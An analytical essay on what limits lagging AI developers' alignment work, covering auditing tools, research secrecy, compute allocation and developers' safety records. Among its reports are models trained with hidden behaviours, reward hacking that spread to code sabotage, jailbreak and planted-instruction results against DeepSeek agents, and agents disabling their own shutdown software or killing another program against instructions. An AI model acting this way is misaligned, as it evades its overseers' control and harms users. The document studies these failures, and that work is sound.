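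The training software is mostly free, but some faults in it produce no error message. For example, software that reformats a growing conversation at every turn can change the earlier turns, so the model is trained on text it never generated. Chang and colleagues report that developers rarely publish the engineering details that made a training stage work. They also admit that some of their own conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, and that although their order of stages worked, they have not shown it to be the best.

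After training a model, the company has to audit it for bad behaviour that the company did not intend. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool that anyone can use on any language model. One model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for models to detect that they are being tested. The third version, released in May 2026, can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. By then Anthropic had used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An independent non-profit now develops the tool, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026).

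Good tools do not guarantee a good audit. *AuditBench* (2026) introduces 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked directly. The paper also introduces an AI investigator that uses various auditing tools. Some tools that did well when tested separately failed to improve the investigator's results. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and an auditor doesn't normally know how a model learned its behaviour.

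When an audit or a customer complaint reveals a problem, researchers have to find its cause. If the model flatters people, the cause may be the human comparisons, the reward model, the choice of prompts or something in the base model. Researchers can test earlier versions of the model to find the stage at which the flattery began, compare the reward model's scores for flattering and frank answers, or retrain without a suspect dataset. Each retraining takes time and computing power, so it helps to guess the likely cause first.

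A model's misbehavior can originate in a seemingly unrelated part of its training. Gleave describes Anthropic research in which a model learned to cheat in its coding exercises, then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging code to make future cheating easier. A team that searched its safety data for the cause of the sabotage would not find it there. Because Anthropic published this result, other teams now know to check their coding rewards, but they don't know to check for causes that researchers haven't yet discovered or haven't published.

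Finally, someone has to decide whether the model is good enough to release. No published method settles how much flattery is too much, or whether a late fix has removed a fault or only hidden it from the test. Even experienced developers sometimes get this wrong. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a model update because it was so sycophantic that users complained and newspapers reported it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, while outsiders often do not. Companies that are behind rarely learn what a leading company nearly released and why it decided against it.

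### What happened when outsiders copied the methods

Maiya and colleagues' study is the most complete open version of a method that leading companies use for alignment. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, they wanted to give a model a lasting character, and they trained three open-weight models to adopt 11 different characters. A larger model answered prompts in the chosen character, while the smaller model being trained answered them normally. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers. Finally, the smaller model wrote descriptions of itself and talked with a copy of itself, which produced 12,000 more training examples.

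The researchers measured the result by telling each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without revealing which, then having another model guess the choice from the answer. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards, so the same constitution had given different models similar characters. These characters also withstood attempts to break them better than characters created by instructions alone, and the training caused little or no loss of general ability.

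The study is good evidence that outsiders can shape how a small model behaves. But all three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and nobody can compare the method with Anthropic's until Anthropic publishes its own. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, works at Anthropic, so the study doesn't test whether a team could have done this from published sources alone. One of the 11 characters was a saboteur that hid malice in helpful-sounding advice, which shows that the method can install a bad character as well as a good one. Someone still has to detect which kind a model has.

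Constitutional AI has had more mixed results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* reports that the method makes models considerably less harmful but also less helpful. It also cites a replication with Meta's Llama 3 8B in which the model collapsed, meaning its output degraded after it trained on generated text. A lagging developer that followed the published steps on a small model might therefore end up with a worse product and not know why.

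Outsiders have usually taken a shortcut when copying deliberative alignment. OpenAI used a reasoning model to produce training examples for itself, but according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), later versions often have a stronger model teach a weaker one. Larger teachers produced safer examples. The shortcut lets a team use judgement that someone else trained into the teacher. Amazon's recipe partly does the same, since several of its 17 datasets contain answers from models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. The shortcut works only while a better-behaved model is available to learn from, and the student may pick up the teacher's faults.

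### What physicists could not learn from papers

The best-known study of tacit knowledge concerns a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had all needed visits, telephone calls or someone who moved from a laboratory with a working laser. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

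Collins later explained one cause of failure to Physics Today. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show that the length of one wire mattered. Scientists working from it naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the laser too long and gave it too much inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current). Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen the capacitor held close to the top on a metal frame.

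Written instructions could also make something unimportant seem essential. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third filed them roughly to shape, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The inventors couldn't have warned everybody, because they did not fully understand the laser themselves. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

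*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. It argues that if nobody designed them for long enough, the skill would die with the designers, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of the research, reports that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet designers still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the original.

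These delays are weaker evidence than they first appear. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have been slow even with skilled bomb designers. Britain's experience suggests that hiring a few people who have done the work is not always enough, since each may know only part of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a team willing to take shortcuts might make a crude bomb fairly quickly. Similarly, a company may be able to make a model polite enough to sell long before it can make one trustworthy enough to run a laboratory.

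### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Model weights are easier to copy than lasers. Physics Today quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store and transfer by impersonal means, including computer files, which covers weights and code. A company that downloads a well-behaved open-weight model gets everything its makers' judgement contributed to it without having to acquire that judgement. The laser study therefore doesn't apply to a company that only wants to run the model.

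In some cases, the company can now also repeat the training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, comes with its training data, code, preference pairs and a copy of the model from each stage of post-training. In *WildTrace* (2026), researchers studying how to detect training data reran the post-training of Ai2's Olmo 3 and needed only eight processors for the DPO stage. Nobody in Collins's study had anything nearly as complete to work from.

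Even with an open recipe, researchers may have to work out missing details. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the post-training of an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2. Ai2 had not released the settings or code version for its reinforcement learning runs. Its experiment names included learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the model) of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but its published commands used 5 × 10⁻⁷. The outside researchers followed the published commands and finished the work without having to visit Ai2.

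A recipe is harder to apply to a model other than the one it was developed for. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied Ai2's recipe to several base models. Ai2 had built its 378,301 preference pairs from its own model's answers, so the other models had to train on pairs suited to a different model's mistakes. The researchers also had to change how each training sequence began and shorten some sequences. They found that models trained identically except for their random starting points fail against different attacks. A developer that copies a recipe exactly therefore can't assume that its model will have the original's weaknesses or match its safety record.

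More basically, alignment is harder to copy than a laser because success is harder to recognize. The physicists knew they had succeeded when the laser worked, but a company that has trained a model to seem honest has no equally clear sign that the model is honest. A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), is closer to this problem because it concerns a measurement. Russian physicists had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the result. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. In an alignment audit, there may be no correct result to compare with.

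American nuclear weapons designers also depended on expertise beyond their written methods. By 1995, they had programs of up to a million lines for modelling explosions, yet they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced designers. Their view deserves weight because they used the programs every day and knew where the programs went wrong, although experts, including alignment researchers, have an interest in believing themselves irreplaceable.

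### What companies have stopped publishing

Gleave says that a few years ago public papers covered the core of how to train a language model, though getting it to work was fiddly. By late 2025 companies relied more on post-training and new designs that they kept secret, and outsiders did not know even the size of the best models. Chang and colleagues complain that most published accounts of post-training lack detail, and that the details a team would need are the "least disclosed". Google DeepMind's delay in publishing some of its research, mentioned earlier, is part of the same trend.

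However, companies have become more open about the behaviour they want and the tests they use. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023, but its replacement was secret until late 2025, when Richard Weiss got a newly released Claude model to reproduce much of it (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and published a full version within weeks. A developer that lags behind can therefore learn what behaviour the leading companies want and test whether its own model shows it, but it has to work out much of the training itself.

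*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding alignment research: it could help people misuse AI, and it may contain trade secrets. The paper proposes four levels of disclosure, one of which lets approved outsiders check the weights or test results without making them public. It follows the example of the drug industry, where companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. Such disclosure would help regulators decide whether a method works. Less advanced developers would also learn that it works, but they still couldn't copy it.

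Collins found less formal kinds of secrecy among the laser builders, who mostly claimed to be open. Some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, knowing that a newcomer would not think to ask about the details that mattered. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that the information in an article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". If alignment papers are like that, much of what looks like tacit knowledge is information that companies withhold and could share if they chose to.

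### How far a small team could get

The Amazon recipe is the strongest evidence that published methods are enough. It has 22 authors, and it produced a model that beat the original developer's own version on every reported benchmark except creative writing. The largest training stage took about 13 days on 512 processors, which would cost about $400,000 at an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour. Any company able to train a capable model could afford that. Chang and colleagues think a team with a few dozen machines could follow the recipe.

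The recipe is less impressive as a guide to alignment. Its final stage aims at helpful and harmless answers, but the benchmarks test reasoning, coding, instruction following and conversation quality, not whether the model gives harmful answers. A small team could reproduce every stage, get excellent scores, and still know very little about how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it or when it has a chance to cheat. The team could use Petri to learn more, but might then find a problem that the recipe doesn't explain how to fix.

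The banister rail, the coding exercises that led to sabotage, and the failed experiments that Amazon reported and most companies do not are among the reasonable grounds for thinking that experience is essential and that a beginner would get stuck here. But experienced teams get stuck too. Gleave says that companies have tried hard to stop their coding models from cheating, because cheating makes the products less useful, but his own engineers still run into it often. A lagging developer that hired a veteran would get better-informed guesses about problems like this, but still wouldn't have a solution.

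A small, competent team using published methods, data and specifications can probably produce an assistant that behaves acceptably in ordinary conversation. It is much less certain whether the team could diagnose an unfamiliar failure, or how much experience would help. AuditBench could test this directly. Experienced alignment researchers and good machine learning engineers new to the subject could each spend a week on the same models, and the difference in how many hidden behaviours they found would show how much the experience helped. It would also be worth giving some of the newcomers an hour a day on the telephone with an expert, because eight of the 12 links through which the laser spread needed only visits and calls, not a long stay at another laboratory.

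## How to tell whether people, compute, techniques or willingness is the constraint

A small alignment team could mean that experts are scarce or that the company's leaders never wanted more of them. To tell which, we need a definition of a binding constraint that doesn't depend on headcount, and some idea of what evidence each kind of shortage would produce.

### Which input would help most

Economists usually identify the constraint by comparing marginal returns, meaning the improvement from adding more of one input while everything else stays the same. The binding constraint is then the input that would improve alignment most if the developer doubled it alone.

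The answer depends on how easily one input can stand in for another. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

A = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

A is the amount of alignment progress, L is the number of researchers, K is the compute they can use, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much researchers matter. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If it is below 1, researchers and compute are complements, so a team with too few chips soon runs out of useful work. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, so researchers who can run only a few experiments can compensate by choosing them carefully, and a company with few researchers but plenty of chips can compensate by testing many more ideas.

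Take a lagging developer with a = 0.5, L = 10 (researchers) and K = 100 (compute), in arbitrary units. When r = −1, A is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/100), or about 18.2. Doubling the researchers raises A to 33.3, while doubling the compute raises it only to 19.0. When r = 0.5, A starts at 43.3 and rises to 52.4 with double the researchers or 74.9 with double the compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling researchers | Gain from doubling compute |
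|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (r = −1) | 83% | 5% |
| 1 (r approaches 0) | 41% | 41% |
| 2 (r = 0.5) | 21% | 73% |

The company has the same staff and chips in both rows, but it is short of people in the top row and of compute in the bottom row, so you can't tell which row applies by counting its staff.

Identifying the constraint requires the weight a as well as the elasticity, because the units are arbitrary. If we measured compute in units ten times as large, K would be 10, and a would have to change to describe the same company. The constraint can also change as inputs grow. At an elasticity of 0.5, once this laggard had 100 researchers, doubling either input would add 33% to progress. A funder also has to consider prices. In the top row, if doubling the researchers cost more than about 18 times as much as doubling the compute, compute would give more progress per dollar even though people were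 the binding constraint.

### Estimates for AI research

Nobody seems to have estimated this elasticity for alignment. The closest attempt is for AI research in general, and it produced two opposite results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips. This is much more likely if researchers and compute are substitutes.

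The study assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute could presumably replace people easily. An elasticity of substitution of 2 would mean that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2% more compute per employee.

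The basic model estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and compute, which makes them strong substitutes. A second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and experiments are almost perfect complements. The results differ because models grew so quickly. Compute became cheaper per unit, but the price of an experiment on a frontier-sized model rose faster than wages.

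For the laggard above, an elasticity of 2.58 implies a gain of 17% from doubling its researchers and 78% from doubling its compute. If the elasticity is zero and K counts experiments, doubling its researchers would add 100% and doubling its experiments would add nothing.

Both estimates have problems. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes it constant. The data therefore can't show companies trading researchers against experiments, and they concede that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The higher estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar,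 but 0.89 is just below 1, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes.

Other researchers have mostly had to assume a value for the elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch as knowing of "no good estimate". Epoch did think that complementarity in other industries was a reason to expect some here. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula with an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of American spending on research and development. With those values, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 62%, and doubling the other input would raise it by 23%, regardless of how much of each the company started with.

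More recent papers distinguish the possible constraints but do not measure them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, data, and the compute used for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that different research tasks are complements and leaves the experimental compute bottleneck to future research.

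Even a reliable estimate for AI research might not apply to alignment. The headcounts in Whitfill and Wu's data include product and operations staff, and the model treats every employee as equally skilled, but a company that is behind needs to know whether a few experienced people are worth more than many beginners. The method also assumes that a company can buy more compute when compute gets cheaper, whereas an alignment team usually gets whatever its managers allocate. Alignment projects also differ in how much compute they need. Rewriting a constitution takes very little, while testing how oversight holds up during a frontier model's reinforcement learning takes a lot, so a company could be short of people for one project and short of chips for the next.

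### Adding techniques and willingness

Techniques affect how much a given team can achieve, so we can add them to the formula as a multiplier, T. Willingness is the share of the company's people and compute that its leaders give to alignment, s. If L and K now stand for everything the company has, then:

A = T × (a(sL)^r + (1 − a)(sK)^r)^(1/r)

Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff and 10,000 units of compute, and gives alignment 1% of each. Alignment then gets 10 people and 100 units of compute, the same as the laggard above. If the company's leaders raised the share to 2%, A would double at any elasticity, because both inputs would double. Doubling T would also double A.

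The doubling test therefore always favours willingness and techniques over people or compute alone. This follows from the algebra and doesn't show that unwilling leaders are usually to blame. Asking what could change is more useful. Leaders who give alignment 1% can decide to double that next quarter, but nobody can double the quality of the available techniques just by deciding to.

The formula also makes reassigning staff look too easy. If the company moved ten product engineers to alignment, it would have more people on the problem but no more alignment experience. It could increase its compute for alignment at once, but it could add expertise only as fast as it could hire or train people. A company that suddenly became willing to do more alignment work might then face a shortage of experienced people that its earlier indifference had hidden.

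Few companies disclose anything close to the share of their compute that goes to alignment. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, the figure was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute for work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability compute. The figures cover safety in general, so the share for alignment must be smaller unless that mixed work was mostly alignment. Anthropic published them to show outsiders how it allocates compute, which is one of three things it tracks in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. No comparable figure exists for a lagging developer.

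### Why an unwilling company looks short of experts

What a company will pay for another researcher depends on how much she would improve alignment and how much its leaders value the improvement. For the laggard with ten researchers and an elasticity of 0.5, an eleventh would raise A by about 9%. If the leaders valued their present level of alignment at $100 million a year, and further improvements at the same rate, she would be worth about $9 million a year to them. If they valued it at $2 million a year, she would be worth about $180,000 a year, well below the bottom of METR's advertised salary range, so they wouldn't advertise the job.

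According to the formula, more researchers would help most in both cases. An outsider who looked only at the company's small team and poor results would conclude that it lacked experts, and might pay to train some. But the company with the $2 million valuation would not hire them. If a funder offered it four alignment researchers for free, it might move four of its own to product work, leaving its alignment team no larger.

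Willingness may also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. It says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it did so "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. OpenAI is arguing there for rules that would also bind its rivals, so it has a reason to emphasize the disadvantage. Still, leaders who would spend 10% on alignment if everyone else did may spend 2% when they expect to be alone. Regulation could raise that share without changing anyone's mind about how important alignment is.

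### What each shortage would look like

Each explanation predicts different behaviour, although most of the signs have more than one possible cause.

| Constraint | What we should see | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| People | High offers to alignment researchers, posts that stay open, better models after experienced people join | Slow or fussy hiring; high pay for AI staff of every kind |
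| Compute | Researchers with worked-out plans they can't run | Leaders who have the chips but give them to other teams |
| Techniques | The most careful developers fail in the same way as everyone else | All of them neglecting the same problem |
| Willingness | No vacancies, and cheap, well-known fixes left unused | Nobody at the company knowing about the fixes |

High pay is weak evidence by itself that people are the constraint. AI companies have also been hiring economists and philosophers, and Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in such fields. That doesn't show that a shortage of economists is holding back AI progress. Stronger evidence would be a company that offers alignment researchers more than it offers equally experienced engineers on its product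 teams and still can't fill the posts.

Improvement after hiring is more informative, but only if the company changed little else at the time. A lagging company that hires a well-known specialist may also have just been through a scandal, and it may add compute and delay a release around the time she arrives. Before crediting her expertise, we would want to see her team fix a problem that earlier teams had tried and failed to fix with similar resources.

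Whether compute is the constraint depends partly on whether the company has chips it could reassign. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra for safety must come from the other two. In the model, which of these is the smaller sacrifice depends on how much customers would gain if the company finished its frontier research sooner. A large developer can nearly always find compute for alignment by giving up something else, so when it says its alignment team lacks compute, it has usually chosen to use that compute elsewhere. A university group that can't afford to run a large model at all is actually short of compute.

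Failures that the leading developers share are the best evidence that techniques are missing. Coding models, for example, still cheat despite companies' efforts to stop them. A lagging developer whose models cheat in the same way may lack nothing that the leaders have. But if its models also flatter users far more than the leaders' models do, missing techniques can't explain the difference unless the leaders have kept some secret.

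A lack of expertise and a lack of willingness are the hardest two constraints to tell apart. A company that releases models without running a free auditing tool such as Petri may have nobody who can interpret the results, or it may not care about them. The simplest test is for an outside researcher to report a specific fault to the company, along with a fix that would take an engineer a week. A company that only lacked expertise should respond within a month or two. A company that still hasn't responded after a year has chosen not to. The test works less well for faults that are expensive to fix, because a willing company might reasonably fix something else first.

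A funder could also offer to lend a lagging developer an experienced researcher for six months, or to provide compute that only alignment staff may use, and see which the company accepts and how it uses them. If the company turned down both, it would be hard to argue that it was short of either. It might refuse because of legitimate worries about confidentiality, though, so the offers would need terms that other developers had already accepted.

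### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI's Superalignment team had experts and still couldn't do some of the work it had planned. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling systems smarter than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to that amount before it closed (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

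The team's compute came from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

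Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was to be calculated, which one source told Kahn nobody ever explained. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth year. In 2026, Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that the team received around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would be far too little under the first two readings, which are more natural, but it would fit the third. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had since tripled, the full 20% would have been less than 7% of the new total.

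A lack of people does not explain this case well. The team had about 25 members when it closed, and its two leaders were among the most experienced alignment researchers anywhere. Hiring five more people would have left each member with less compute. The team had plans it could not run, as we would expect in a compute shortage, and it did face one. But OpenAI had the chips and gave them to other work, so the company's constraint looks more like willingness.

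Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, may have cared about alignment but thought the Superalignment team's experiments were a poor use of scarce chips. After Leike left, they described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. It would also help to know how often OpenAI turned down other teams. If it refused most of their requests for extra compute too, its refusals to the Superalignment team would by themselves be weak evidence about its attitude to safety, though that wouldn't explain why a team that had been publicly promised compute fared no better than the rest. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been team members with a grievance.

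The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had struggled to get compute from the start. Several thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to get compute for the team. If so, an expert's standing with the leadership can matter as much as her skill.

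*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the overhead of monitoring that the company introduced in August 2026. This doesn't fulfill OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20%, because a company can use a lot of compute to monitor its models while doing little research on how to align them.

Better records would have prevented most of the dispute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the processor-hours and purpose of every job it runs, and publish the totals. They want this mainly to check whether companies have slowed their capability research. They believe additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect the change in their example, where capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the 6% is a share of all compute,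 it is several times larger than the 1 to 2% that the Superalignment team reportedly received, so an auditor looking for alignment work would need to examine those jobs separately.

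## What the record of less careful developers shows

OpenAI's Superalignment team had experts but few of the chips it had been promised. Most of the less careful developers have no comparable team, so their records are a more direct test of the claim that they lack expertise. xAI seems mainly unwilling to do the work, rather than unable. Models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have resisted misuse poorly, though some of these developers have improved quickly. Meta has spent enormous sums on researchers, but there is little public sign that many of them work on alignment. However, the most serious failures to become public in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more alignment researchers than any of the less careful developers is known to have.

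### xAI and Grok

xAI is not short of money or chips. It runs one of the world's largest AI computing clusters, in Memphis, and SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. It can also hire for post-training on a large scale. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), hundreds of subject experts work on the human data team that trains its model, Grok. In June, xAI put an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet business in charge of them.

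Grok's best-known failures in 2025 came from its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In May, it started raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised stricter review of such changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for about 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI removed the instructions and promised to publish the new prompt.

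If that account is right, Grok was following its instructions fairly closely, and the July failure was misalignment only in the broad sense that xAI did not want the result. Fixing it required no rare skill. An experienced alignment researcher might have guessed that telling a model to copy its users' tone would go wrong on X, but anyone could have found this out by testing the new prompt on a few hundred hostile posts. xAI must have known that prompt changes were risky, because it had promised better checks only two months earlier.

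The next failure was mostly misuse. In late December 2025, users began using Grok to undress people in photographs. It made more than a million sexualised images, some of them of minors, according to TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then the images had been spreading for weeks, although other companies already had filters to prevent such edits.

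Former employees say the lack of restrictions was deliberate. One told The Verge that Musk had pushed to make the model less restricted and saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The former employee also said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI, alleging that it dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety problems (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). These claims come from former employees, some of them probably angry, and Kim's lawsuit does not establish that his allegations are true.

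xAI's public conduct is consistent with their account, however. When Musk reorganised the company in February 2026, he named four core areas: the chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a project to run a software company with AI agents. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). xAI has a written risk framework with numerical thresholds, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a release decision.

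There seems to be no public record of xAI hiring alignment specialists after either failure, and the company has been shrinking. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok left after the SpaceX acquisition, some for Meta and Thinking Machines. xAI might therefore struggle to recruit an alignment specialist even if it tried. But xAI laid off or fired some of those who left, and it already had an experienced safety researcher, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser. He couldn't do a team's work alone, but he could have told the company to test its prompts.

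### DeepSeek's defences against misuse

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, publishes the weights of its models. American export controls limit its access to the best chips, so compute is a more plausible constraint for DeepSeek than for xAI.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that a third party had planted where the agents would encounter them (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In one such test, an older DeepSeek model tried to leak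 login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*).

Both tests measure resistance to people who want to cause harm. They provide little evidence about what the model does when nobody is attacking it, which matters more for alignment.

Part of the gap in CAISI's comparison may come from filters rather than training. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, without any filters that DeepSeek applies to its own service, while a customer of a closed American model gets the model and the company's filters together. Filters probably don't explain the whole gap, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight too. The presentation may also be politically slanted. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and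 The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has an agenda of its own. But slant could hardly explain the difference between 8% and 94%.

DeepSeek could easily have made its model refuse more often. STAR-1, the work of outside researchers, needed only about 1,000 training examples to teach reasoning models to apply a safety policy. Training on so few examples takes very little compute, so a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's weak refusals. DeepSeek's engineers also had the skill, having trained one of the world's best reasoning models. The company probably left the refusals weak because it had other priorities.

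CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, but published results only for capability and cost, so it would be wrong to apply the 94% to DeepSeek's current models.

### A test of misalignment in a DeepSeek model

The best public evidence about misalignment in DeepSeek's models comes from Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026, it ran 34 evaluations of an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to see whether it would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

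When warned that it was about to be shut down, the agent disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the instructions also explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program. According to Fangcun, the model's drive to finish a job could override caution.

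The model still did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

This excessive drive to finish the task doesn't seem limited to companies with few alignment specialists. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, found a similar pattern in o3, a model from the better-staffed OpenAI. The model often sabotaged its own shutdown, but did so much less often when told to allow it. The two groups used different tests, so we can't use their results to rank the companies.

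Nobody outside DeepSeek knows who made V4.1 safer. The Future of Life Institute found no technical safety papers by the company up to May 2026, and DeepSeek did not answer its survey. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's own account, which describes safety evaluations, adversarial testing, and specialised training data meant to align models with human values. Either DeepSeek has competent people who don't publish, or it could make these improvements without specialists. In both cases, its lack of visible alignment staff is weak evidence of what it can do.

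### Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba

Z.ai is the only Chinese developer with an available figure for safety staff. In the survey at the back of the index, it reported more than 10 technical staff in its Safety Center. They work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers to detect harmful requests.

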